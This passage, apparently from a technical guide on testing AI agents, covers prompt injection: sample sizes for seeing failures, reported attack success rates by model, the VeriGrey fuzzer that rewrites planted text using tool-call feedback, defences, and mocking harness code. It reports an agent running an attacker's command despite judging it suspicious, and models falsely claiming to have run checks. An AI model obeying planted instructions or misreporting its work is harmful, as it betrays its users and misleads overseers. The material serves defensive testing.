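The formula for repeated questioning, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that n independent runs show a failure at least once, where p is now the share of runs that fail. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

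n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, n is 148.3, so the tester needs 149 runs.

| Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Testing each of the office assistant's 17 channels 149 times would take 2,533 runs. A small firm might use most of its runs on mail, web pages and notes, where strangers can write, and accept weaker results for its standing instructions.

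The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3%. For any large number n of clean runs, the bound is approximately 3/n. If the assistant handles 50 such requests a day, a 3% rate would mean three failures every two days, so failures could still be frequent in use even after 100 clean runs. With one failure in 100 runs, the upper bound rises to 4.7%.

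These figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of the same email aren't independent samples of all the emails the assistant might receive. Suppose the tester runs ten emails ten times each without a failure. If each email always passes or always fails, the repeats add nothing, and the test amounts to ten observations, with an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. In practice the upper bound lies between that 26% and the 3% that 100 independent runs would give. Running 100 different emails once each is better for learning about mail in general, while running one email 100 times measures how often that email causes a failure.

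Heaton gives a case where it matters whether repeated runs are independent. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces the user's approval of each action with an automatic check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always came out alike, it would be 4.1%. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the scenarios, however many times each scenario is repeated. Rehberger's attack was of a different kind and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

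### One attempt and many attempts

An attack success rate can mean the share of single attempts that succeed, or the share of targets for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The first helps predict how many hostile emails out of a thousand will work. The second matters more when an attacker can keep sending emails until one works.

If attempts were independent, the same formula with k in place of n would give the second rate. Results for Claude Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* show how far that calculated rate can be from the measured one. The last column of the table uses an invented set of targets, in which 9.4% of attempts succeed against half the targets and none succeed against the rest.

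| Attempts | Measured | Predicted from independent attempts | Invented mix of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 31% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 50% |

The invented mix comes closer at 100 attempts because repeated attempts help only against targets that can be broken at all. Whenever targets differ in difficulty, the formula that assumes independent attempts predicts too many successes. A tester should therefore measure the success rate at k attempts directly.

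Success rates also differ between attackers. One tally of public competitions on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which broke a model's safeguards. The 4,508 participants sent over 1,200 messages each on average, but only 1,179 of them (26%) ever succeeded. Nearly all would have succeeded at least once if every attempt had had the same independent 2.8% chance.

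Attempts within one conversation can also build on each other. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, in which a user tried to talk the model out of a refusal. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% over several turns. The rate against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell instead, to about 8%, the lowest multi-turn rate of any model tested. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate from 88% by more than 40 percentage points. These attacks came from the user, so the rates are weak evidence about planted emails. But since multi-turn attacks raised the rate for Gemini 3 Pro and lowered it for Nova 2 Lite, a tester can't use either the single-prompt or the multi-turn rate to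 estimate the other.

Even a success rate per attempt doesn't show how the successes were spread across environments. Anthropic reported browser results as a percentage of all attacks, with up to 100 attempts in each environment. Suppose an attacker makes 3,000 attempts, 100 in each of 30 environments, and 1.4% succeed. Those 42 successes might all be in one badly protected environment, or there might be at least one in every environment.

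### Developers' results by input surface

Results from the model's developer can give a tester a first estimate if they include the test conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers coding, computer use and browser use separately. VentureBeat reports the card's results by surface, number of attempts and use of safeguards, and reports similar results for Claude Opus 4.8.

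| Model | Surface | What the figure counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker | Share of all attacks that succeed | 8.0% | 1.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | Successes in 200 attempts | 0% | – | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | Success on a single attempt | 17.8% | – | VentureBeat |
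| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking | At least one success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding with thinking on, adaptive attacker | Share of single attempts that succeed | 7.03% | 2.09% | VentureBeat |

Attack success varies greatly by surface. On a graphical interface, most attackers who kept trying succeeded against Opus 4.6, although its coding result alone would suggest it was immune. The coding rows can't show whether Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.6, because the attackers and environments may have differed.

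The choice of attacks matters as much. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time, a fourteenth of the adaptive attacker's rate in coding. On the same benchmark, the success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within 15 attempts. The test used 1,130 attacks over 28 scenarios, according to thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

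The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser across 129 scenarios. That result depended on additional safeguards, and thespacelab.tv notes that some attacks succeeded without them. Counting each scenario once, zero successes in 129 scenarios gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the attack success rate for scenarios of the same kind. A firm that uses the model through its own harness may not have those safeguards, in which case the result would not apply to its assistant.

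Results for models from different companies are further apart. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in December 2026, Gray Swan's figures for success within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for the open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. By then Gray Swan was publishing results from version 2.0 of its benchmark, so it would be unwise to rank Argon's 2.3% against Opus 5's 2.0% from July without checking that both come from the same version.

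Low scores also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is one reason OpenAI trained a model to generate stronger attacks.

A developer's figure can still help a tester plan. Suppose 0.2% of single attempts succeed against the model the firm's assistant uses, and that this rate also holds for an office mailbox, which the table doesn't cover. A test with 100 hostile emails would then have only an 18% chance of showing at least one failure, and the tester would need 1,497 emails for a 95% chance.

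## Using feedback to choose the next input

A tester who discards every input that didn't cause a failure also discards the near misses. If a hostile email makes the office assistant open the price list but not send it, that email is a better starting point for the next attempt than one the assistant ignored. Greybox fuzzers keep near misses automatically, but they need a different measure of progress for agents than for conventional programs.

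### Why branch coverage is a weak guide for agents

Branch coverage is useful feedback on a conventional program because the program's decisions are coded as branches. For example, a calendar importer runs code for a repeating event that it doesn't run for a one-time event. Coverage feedback also matters when a language model writes the tests. *Planning to Explore* (2026) had models propose test plans for ordinary code and found that, without coverage feedback, the models' choice among the plans was "practically random".

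In an agent, the model makes most of the decisions, and the harness runs the same loop around it. Once a tester has given the office assistant a dozen ordinary tasks that together use all its tools, the harness has little new code left to run. A hostile email could then make the assistant search the firm's files and mail one to a stranger without reaching any new branches, so a fuzzer guided by branch coverage would discard it. The same fuzzer might keep a harmless email because the network failed during that run and triggered the retry code.

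Recording what happens inside the model wouldn't solve this, because a model performs much the same arithmetic whatever the text means, and outsiders can't instrument a hosted model. Branch coverage is still useful for testing the tools' own code. *ToFu* (2026) fuzzes an agent's tools one at a time, fits the mutated values to each tool's schema, and keeps the values that increase coverage.

### How VeriGrey uses tool calls

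VeriGrey, the testing program by Zhang and colleagues, uses the sequence of tool calls in place of branches. A campaign has a fixed user task and several injection tasks, which are the unwanted actions that the planted text tries to cause. It runs as follows:

1. The tester wraps each tool in a small logging function. It records the tool's name and arguments, then runs the tool as usual.
2. VeriGrey makes one seed for each injection task from a standard template.
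3. It picks a seed, and a language model rewrites the planted text so that the unwanted action appears to belong to the user's task, using the tool calls from the earlier attempt as a guide.
4. The agent runs with the new text. If it carries out the injection task, VeriGrey saves the text as a vulnerability.
5. VeriGrey compares the run's tool sequence with all earlier ones. If the sequence is new, the text becomes a seed.
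6. The seed earns one mutation for calling a new tool, one for a new transition (a tool called directly after another for the first time) and one for a new sequence. The total is the number of variants VeriGrey makes when it next picks that seed.

The three criteria overlap. A sequence with a new transition is always new, and a new tool also brings a new transition unless it is the only call in the run. So a new tool usually leads to three mutations, a new transition between known tools leads to two, and a new arrangement of known transitions leads to one.

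Suppose the user asks the office assistant to book the meeting that a supplier proposed by mail, and the injection task is to send the firm's price list to an outside address. The database already holds the sequence from a control run without planted text: read_mail, read_calendar, create_event. The tester then tries five variants of the email in order:

| Run | Tool calls | New tool | New transition | New sequence | Mutations earned |
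|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | read_mail, read_calendar, create_event | No | No | No | 0 |
| B | read_mail, search_files, read_calendar, create_event | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| C | read_mail, search_files, read_calendar | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| D | read_mail, search_files, create_event | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| E | read_mail, search_files, send_mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

In run E, the send_mail stub records the price list going to the outside address, so the attack has succeeded. A fuzzer that records only success would treat runs A to D alike. Tool feedback distinguishes them, and run B gets the most further attempts because the email made the assistant search the files.

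The score measures novelty rather than danger, so the run would also have received three mutations if the assistant had reacted to the email by saving a warning with write_note.

The tester also has to decide how different a call must be to count as new. VeriGrey labels each call with its arguments as well as its name. If any difference in the arguments counts, almost every run looks new, because searches for "price list" and "prices" are different calls. But comparing only the names would treat a message to a colleague the same as one to a stranger. For the office assistant, a reasonable compromise is to sort arguments into a few categories, such as recipients inside and outside the firm. The log should also include the sub-agent's calls, labelled separately.

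Random variation can produce new sequences too. If the assistant skips read_calendar in 10% of ordinary runs, the first skip looks like progress even though the email didn't cause it. Running the harmless control 20 times beforehand gives an 88% chance of recording that sequence.

### The AgentDojo results

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents that use tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing each user task with every injection task in its environment gives 629 security cases. After each run, ordinary code rather than a model judge checks the environment to determine whether the attack succeeded.

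VeriGrey and a black-box baseline each ran one campaign for every combination of 97 user tasks and three models, making 582 campaigns in total. Each campaign ended when every injection task had succeeded once or after 100 executions of the agent. The table gives the average share of injection tasks that succeeded at least once, with the workspace shown separately because it most resembles the office assistant.

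| Model | Baseline, all environments | VeriGrey, all environments | Baseline, workspace | VeriGrey, workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 16.1% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 9.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 40.2% | 63.7% |

VeriGrey did better with all three models, but the gain ranged from 10.6 percentage points with Gemini to 33.0 with GPT-4.1. The same model ran the agent and rewrote the planted text, so each row reflects both how vulnerable the model is as a target and how effective it is as an attacker. The campaigns also aren't independent trials, because the same injection tasks recur for every user task in an environment. They averaged 8.7 injection tasks each, compared with 6.5 in AgentDojo's first version, so these rates aren't directly comparable with results on the original 629 cases.

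### How much the feedback contributes

VeriGrey differs from the baseline in two ways: it uses tool feedback, and it ties the planted text to the user's task instead of rewriting it at random. Zhang and colleagues switched off each change separately with GPT-4.1. Together with the main results, this gives all four combinations:

| Rewriting and injection tasks | Without tool feedback | With tool feedback |
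|---|---|---|
| Random rewriting, all tasks | 37.7% | 44.0% |
| Rewriting tied to the user's task, all tasks | 59.6% | 70.7% |
| Random rewriting, hard tasks | 11.3% | 13.4% |
| Rewriting tied to the user's task, hard tasks | 21.6% | 43.3% |

Most of the 33-point gain comes from the rewriting, which adds 21.9 points even without feedback. Feedback then adds another 11.1. (The VeriGrey paper reports that removing the tied rewriting costs 25.8 points, but its own rates differ by 26.7.)

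On hard tasks, feedback adds 21.7 points when the rewriting is tied to the user's task but only 2.1 when it is random. This makes sense because feedback can only select among the near misses that the mutations produce. If the agent ignores every variant, all the runs have the same ordinary sequence, which leaves nothing to select. Zhang and colleagues attribute the large effect on hard tasks to their length, since the feedback favours long and complex sequences. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, though, since full VeriGrey succeeded on 43.3% of the hard tasks but only 30.1% of the medium ones.

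### The strength of the baseline

Zhang and colleagues wrote the VeriGrey baseline themselves, modelling it on AgentVigil, a black-box fuzzer whose code wasn't public at the time. AgentVigil (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) scored each planted text by the share of attacks that succeeded, plus a bonus for succeeding on tasks where every earlier text had failed. When choosing which seed to mutate, it balanced the best seeds against less-tried ones. The baseline has no such scoring and mutates every seed once.

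VeriGrey's baseline also lacks AgentVigil's collection of starting texts, which may matter more. Against an agent based on o3-mini, AgentDojo's handcrafted attacks succeeded 38% of the time, AgentVigil's starting texts 63%, and the texts after ten rounds of fuzzing 71%. The better starting texts thus added 25 percentage points, and the fuzzing added 8. VeriGrey and its baseline both started from a standard template, so comparing them is fair in that respect, but it doesn't show how VeriGrey would compare with the full AgentVigil.

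### Success at least once

VeriGrey's main measure counts an injection task as achieved if it succeeds at least once in the campaign. A campaign of 100 executions with 8.7 injection tasks allows about 11.5 attempts per task. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 4% per attempt would produce the baseline's 37.7%, and about 10% would produce VeriGrey's 70.7%. The real rates probably vary widely between tasks.

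In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested GPT-5 on 80 pairs of user and injection tasks from AgentDojo. They used a model to search for texts to plant, either separately for each pair or for a single text that works across many tasks. The two types of text succeeded in almost the same share of runs (4.5% and 4.7%), but the pair-specific texts succeeded at least once in four attempts on about 14% of the pairs, and the general texts on 30%.

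The 30% figure for four attempts evidently counts a success in any of 24 runs, since Hofer and colleagues tested the text from each attempt six times. Four single runs with an average success rate of 4.7% could break at most 18.8% of the pairs.

A tester who uses VeriGrey's method should run each saved text again, perhaps 20 times. The search saves a text after one successful run, so some saved texts will have succeeded by luck. Because the search selected these texts for their success, their success rate in the reruns doesn't estimate how often ordinary supplier emails cause trouble.

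### Testing defences with a guided search

Zhang and colleagues repeated the GPT-4.1 comparison on 31 user tasks with four defences. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after every tool result. Delimiters mark where tool output begins and ends, and the prompt includes an instruction to ignore any instructions between the marks. A detector stops the run if it classifies a tool result as an attack. A tool filter has the model list the tools the task needs at the start and blocks the rest.

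| Defence | Injection tasks achieved, baseline | Injection tasks achieved, VeriGrey | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.4% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Delimiters | 36.4% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Detector | 5.2% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Tool filter | 12.8% | 17.4% | 81.7% |

How effective a defence appears can depend heavily on the strength of the test. Prompt sandwiching lowered VeriGrey's success rate by only 4.5 percentage points, but a tester who used only the baseline would conclude that it prevents more than half of successful attacks. The detector and the tool filter worked much better against VeriGrey, although the detector also stopped many ordinary tasks. With 31 campaigns per figure, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

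A tool filter would probably block the office assistant from using send_mail while it books a meeting. The filter would offer little protection when the user asks the assistant to answer the supplier, because that task requires send_mail.

VeriGrey's attacks also interfered more with the user's work. Without a defence, the agent completed the user's task in 42.2% of VeriGrey runs, compared with 69.6% of baseline runs. A user might therefore notice some of the successful attacks. A tester should record whether the same run completed both the user's task and the attacker's, since an attack is harder to spot when the user's task still gets done.

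### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Zhang and colleagues tested a real product, the coding agent Gemini CLI, with one bug to fix and ten injection tasks. Five tasks were easy and five were hard, with 50 executions for each set of five. VeriGrey succeeded on nine of the ten tasks, and the baseline succeeded on six. With a tool filter, the counts fell to five and three. The agent ran in a disposable container with all its actions approved in advance, so the results don't show how often a user would have refused an action.

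The trace should include tool arguments as well as tool names. In one of the hard tasks, Gemini CLI failed twice to carry out the injected task, using a different shell command each time, before a later attempt succeeded. All these commands went through the same command-line tool, so a trace of tool names alone could have made the attempts look identical.

The injection task that neither method achieved required installing a missing program first. The agent could install it, but the task description didn't mention this step and none of the generated texts led the agent to do it. Keeping near misses doesn't help when no mutation supplies the missing step.

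To test the personal assistant OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues started from 74 publicly shared skills that security scanners had flagged. They chose ten whose harmful behaviour would be visible in a trace and gave VeriGrey up to 20 runs to find a working variant of each.

| Model | Original skills that caused harm | Skills with a harmful variant |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
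| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

These models are newer than those in the AgentDojo test, and the results suggest that an agent's response to known malicious skills is not enough to judge it by. They are weaker evidence that tool feedback helps, because there was no black-box comparison and no trial without feedback. The rewriting alone might account for the whole difference.

In one run, OpenClaw identified the skill as a probable attack but continued and eventually ran the attacker's command. An oracle that checked the agent's text for signs of suspicion would have counted that run as a pass.

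### Other feedback signals

**A model's score.** Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the agent's first response from 1 to 10 according to how far it seemed to follow the planted instruction. This score can reward partial progress even when the tool calls look normal. GPT-5-mini caught every real success, but only 52.3% of its positive verdicts were correct for the small model Qwen3-4B and 29.4% for GPT-5. The search stopped once the average score passed a threshold, so a false high score could end it with a text that didn't work. It is safer to use the score to rank inputs and a check on the environment to decide when an attack has succeeded.

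**Progress along a known path.** *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares the agent's tool calls with a reference path to the harmful result, so a run that completes three of four steps scores 3/4. AgentDojo supplies a suitable path for each injection task. The score identifies near misses on that path but doesn't count progress by another route. If the path ends in send_mail, the office assistant could get closer to leaking the price list through fetch_page without raising its score.

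**Novelty of the input.** *X-AgentRed* (2026) describes earlier work that rewards a generator for writing prompts unlike its previous ones. This discourages rewordings and doesn't require a trace of the agent's run. However, fifty very different emails can all lead to the same calendar booking. *X-AgentRed* also uses what happened in the run. After a success, it looks for variants that use a different service, and after a failure, it adjusts the conditions at the step where the agent was blocked.

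**Distance to a sink.** Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, tested how text in a skill reaches dangerous operations. Their program, TrustProbe, finds the possible paths in the agent's source code and then chooses seeds by the score

F = σ + 10/(1 + d) − c

with its default settings. Here σ is a model's rating from 0 to 10 of how well the skill's task exercises the intended part of the agent. The distance d is the smallest number of function calls between any code the run reached and the sink. The penalty c adds the number of times TrustProbe has already selected the seed and the number of times it has selected that path. A run that reaches the sink gets 10 points for distance, one that stops a single call away gets 5, and one that stops four calls away gets 2.

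TrustProbe confirmed 104 vulnerabilities in 11 agents, 75 with the initial seeds and 29 through mutation. With random selection instead of the score, mutation found only about 9 (31.0% as many), and without the model's rating it found about 11. The scoring therefore accounted for roughly 20 of the 104 vulnerabilities. Good starting inputs mattered more, as they did for AgentVigil. With generic skills not written for a particular path, TrustProbe found only 44.2% as many vulnerabilities overall.

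Traces can also guide changes to inputs that aren't attacks. Wu and colleagues used them to repair a cooperative user's request until the agent followed a chosen chain of tools.

The signals can be compared on run B, in which the office assistant searched the files but then booked the meeting normally. The reference path is `read_mail`, `search_files`, `send_mail`.

| Signal | Result for run B | What the tester needs | How it can mislead |
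|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | A check on the environment | Gives every failed attack the same score |
| New tool calls | 3 mutations | A trace | Rewards harmless novelty |
| Known path | 2/3 | A trace and a path | Gives no credit for other routes |
| Model's score | Varies with the judge | Extra model calls | Can reward attempts that come to nothing |
| Novelty of the input | Depends only on the email | The earlier emails | Rewards new wording with the same effect |
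| Distance to a sink | Probably the same as for run A | Source code | Misses differences in the model's choice of tool |

The distance to send_mail is probably the same for runs A and B, because every tool call passes through the same part of the harness whether or not the assistant has searched the files. Distance is more useful for measuring how far a value gets inside a tool once the model has called it.

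A tester with access to the trace could start by using new tool calls as feedback, since the log is necessary for other checks anyway. It also helps to add a known path for the few outcomes that would hurt the firm most. A model's score is worth computing mainly when the tool calls no longer distinguish between failed attempts.

### Evidence from newer models

The three models in VeriGrey's main test and GPT-5 all date from 2025. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the VeriGrey comparison on models released later in 2026. The closest recent evidence is the September 2026 TrustProbe study, which used DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also found that feedback helped, but it used different signals and tested only skills.

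Better resistance to attacks could make feedback either more or less useful. Against a model as resistant as Claude Opus 5 was in Gray Swan's test, most campaigns of 100 attempts would have no successes. A fuzzer that records only successes would then have no feedback for choosing its next input, whereas one that also records tool calls might still detect near misses. But if the model ignores every planted text and completes the user's task as usual, its tool calls won't show any progress either.

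Reusing texts from a search against an older model isn't a good substitute for a new search. AgentVigil developed its texts against o3-mini, and they succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 3% of the time, compared with 12% for the simpler handcrafted attacks.

A tester can check whether feedback helps on their own system by running each campaign twice with the same starting seeds, mutation method and number of executions, once with feedback and once choosing seeds at random. They should then compare how many different injection tasks each version achieves and can repeat. If the counts are similar across several user tasks, the tester should improve the starting seeds and the mutation method before trying a more elaborate feedback score.

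## Testing the code that reads the model's output

The model's output is also an input channel, because the harness reads it. Anyone whose text the model has read can influence that output, so the channel is only as trustworthy as the least trusted of those people. The harness is ordinary code, so a tester can fuzz it without running the model.

### Two failures on the office assistant

The user asks the assistant to book a meeting and include the supplier's long agenda. The model reaches its output limit partway through the create_event call, so the JSON ends in the middle of the agenda. The parser raises an error that no code catches. The session ends without a booking, and the user loses the conversation.

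The second failure causes no error. The user asks for totals from a spreadsheet that a supplier sent, and the model writes a short script containing the spreadsheet's file name. The run_script schema requires only a string, so the harness passes the script on unchecked. If the supplier chose a file name that the command line interprets partly as a command, run_script executes that command too.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes real bugs of both kinds. A LangChain parser expected fixed labels and raised an error when a model replied with a greeting. In Gemini CLI, a model wrote a valid commit message with some words in backticks. The shell, which interprets command lines, treated those words as a command and dropped them from the message.

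Sometimes the parser itself is the sink. GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025) describes a parser in vLLM, a program for running models on servers, that evaluated some tool-call parameters as Python code. Any authenticated user who got the model to put code in a parameter could run it on the server before any check inside the tool took place. Another vLLM parser detected tool calls with a search pattern so complex that an attacker could stall the service, according to *CVE-2025-48887 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database.

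### Model outputs behind real bug reports

Chen and colleagues collected 255 bug reports from Codex, Gemini CLI and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. In each one, the failure depended on a particular response from the model.

| What the model did | Reports |
|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction, in well-formed output | 67 |
| Gave a tool an unexpected argument value | 62 |
| Used a format the parser didn't expect | 49 |
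| Took a valid action that the harness couldn't handle | 23 |
| Made a false claim, such as having run a check | 20 |
| Returned an empty response | 12 |
| Produced or retrieved too much text for the context | 11 |
| Used a tool or argument name that doesn't exist | 11 |

These counts show that models produce such outputs in practice, which helps a tester decide what to generate first. They don't measure how often this happens, partly because the study kept only reports that had drawn enough discussion.

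The same kind of output can cause different failures in different harnesses. Unexpected arguments led to a crash in 11 of 12 LangChain reports. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model so it can try again, and 13 of its 29 reports described endless retries. In CrewAI, 5 of 7 users saw a raw programming error instead of an answer. A test that checks only for crashes and hangs would miss the endless retries and raw errors, so the tester also needs a limit on repeated calls and a check on what the user sees.

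The most common symptom across the 255 reports was a wrong result with no warning (108 reports), followed by crashes (71). Ignored instructions and false claims account for 72 of those 108. Malformed test data is unlikely to reveal these 72 failures, because the output that causes them is well formed.

### Replacing the model with generated outputs

To test the harness alone, the tester replaces the model with a mock, an object that has the same interface but returns prepared responses. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. The harness sends its context as usual, receives the prepared response and acts on it. The tester then compares the trace with the expected tool calls.

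Schema-based generation can supply many of the faulty arguments. A set for the office assistant could include these outputs:

| Generated output | Example | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated JSON | A create_event call that ends inside the title | No event, and a new attempt or a clear error |
| Unknown tool name | A call to delete_mail, which doesn't exist | An error, with no similar tool run instead |
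| Wrong type | A number where the guest list should be | Rejected before create_event runs |
| Missing value | A send_mail call without a recipient | Rejected before send_mail runs |
| Repeated call | The same booking request 50 times | One event, and an end to the turn at a set limit |
| Very long value | A note of 10 megabytes | Rejected quickly, with the session still usable |
| Empty response | Neither text nor a tool call | A limited number of retries, with the user's message kept |
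| Valid type, forbidden value | A script that reads outside its permitted folder | Blocked before the script starts |

After each test, the tester should send an ordinary request in the same session to check for lasting damage. In one Gemini CLI report, the number of tool results did not match the number of tool requests, so the model's interface rejected the conversation, and every later message from the user produced the same error.

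If the mock returns a tool call that is already parsed, the test skips the parser. To test the parser too, the mock has to return the raw response, including whatever signal the provider sends when a response is cut off.

According to Kohl and colleagues, mocks respond instantly, give the same response every time and cost nothing per token. Mocks also make rare outputs easy to test. If the real model truncates one call in 10,000, the tester needs nearly 30,000 independent calls for a 95% chance of seeing a truncated output, but can set a mock to return one on the first run.

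A mock can't show whether the real model would ever produce the output being tested. A crash after 50 identical calls is less urgent if the model never repeats itself that often. Parse errors and rejected calls in the deployed assistant's logs give some idea of how often the model produces such output. For free text that outsiders can influence, it is safer to assume that any value may occur, because an attacker can keep trying.

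A mock also can't show whether the model would recover from an error, because it returns its next prepared response regardless of the error. In another Gemini CLI report, the model tried to replace text that didn't exactly match the file, received an error, reread the file and made the same mistake again. It repeated this until it reached the limit or the user closed the session.

Kohl and colleagues deal with this by switching between mocked and real responses. In a test of a driver-assistance agent, the mock handled the greeting and the vehicle check, and the real model then had to find and book an appointment for winter tyres. In a test of the office assistant, the mock could send one truncated booking request and then hand over to the real model. Testers could repeat this 20 times to measure how often the model completes the booking after the error.

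They also caution against mocking every component in a test of how components interact, and they keep some tests of the whole system. They base their claim of lower costs on their own developers' experience, without a measured comparison.

### How well developers test this code

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how thoroughly existing tests exercise such code in ten popular open-source agent systems. They first defined which code depends on model output. Let H be the statements in the harness and S the statements that call the model. The dependent code is then

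D = {h ∈ H : s → h for some s ∈ S},

where s → h means that h depends on s, directly or through other statements.

Code can depend on the model's output through data or control. In the office assistant, the line that copies an event's title out of the model's request has a data dependence. A line that counts failed attempts to parse a request has a control dependence, because it never handles the model's text but runs only if parsing fails. Code that loads the firm's settings at start-up has neither dependence.

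On average, the dependent code made up 22.35% of the lines and 31.71% of the branches in the ten systems. The table gives the results for four of the systems and the average for all ten.

| System | Dependent lines run | Dependent branches taken | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| OpenClaw | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| Browser Use | 28.30% | 25.48% | 25.23% |
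| RD-Agent | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| Average of all ten | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |

The average gives each system equal weight, so it hides a very wide range. Across the whole projects, tests ran 49.48% of lines and took 36.84% of branches. Line coverage was slightly lower for the dependent code and branch coverage slightly higher, so the average doesn't show that developers neglect this code in particular.

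The mutation score measures how well tests detect faults. A program makes small changes to the code under test, one at a time, and each changed copy is a mutant. (In fuzzing, a mutation changes the input.) A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. The score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number created.

For example, the assistant's harness might check that a meeting lasts at most 480 minutes. A mutant changes "at most 480" to "less than 480". A test that books 60 minutes runs this line but passes on both versions, so the mutant survives. A test that books exactly 480 minutes kills the mutant if it also checks whether the event was created. Some mutants behave exactly like the original code, so even excellent tests may not kill every mutant.

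The mutation score reveals weaknesses that line coverage misses. Kimi Code's tests ran almost 93% of the dependent lines but missed 29% of the artificial faults, or mutants. Across the ten systems, about 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and about 26% were in code that tests ran, but no test failed. More inputs could help with the first group, but the second needs stricter checks.

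### Weak coverage of orchestration

Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decisions that depended on model output and checked whether the tests had tried every outcome. The tests had tried every outcome for only 25.57% of the decisions and had not reached 49.86% of them at all.

| Type of decision | Every outcome tested | Never reached |
|---|---|---|
| Handling a tool request | 38.18% | 38.79% |
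| Orchestration | 14.29% | 63.27% |

Orchestration determines which step or agent runs next. In the office assistant, it includes handing a question to the research sub-agent, deciding whether the sub-agent's answer is complete, and ending the turn. These decisions depend on what happened earlier, so a test with a single prepared response rarely reaches them. A tester might need a sequence in which the main agent delegates a question, the sub-agent's search fails, and its second answer is empty.

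Such sequences have to follow the harness's contracts, the rules for the form and order of what its parts exchange. For example, each tool result may have to include the identifier of its request, and if the mock omits it, the harness may reject the result before the code under test runs.

All ten systems used mocks extensively, so mocks alone don't explain the differences in coverage. Kimi Code has reusable helpers that build valid model responses, tool results and whole exchanges. OpenClaw's test setups are less systematic, which makes new sequences harder to build. Xiong and colleagues compared the two as case studies and did not test whether adding helpers to OpenClaw would raise its score.

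### HarnessTester

HarnessTester, a program by Xiong and colleagues, finds dependent code that the existing tests don't reach and uses a language model to write the missing tests. It prompts the model to respect the contracts, and a search tool supplies the relevant definitions from the code. HarnessTester then runs the tests and revises them.

Xiong and colleagues measured how many real faults test generators find, using 250 bugs that developers had already fixed and that the projects' earlier tests could not detect. They gave each generator the location of the bug but not its description or the fix. They counted a result only if the generated test failed on the faulty version, passed on the fixed one and was confirmed by a manual review.

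| Test generator | Historical bugs found | Results rejected in review |
|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 |
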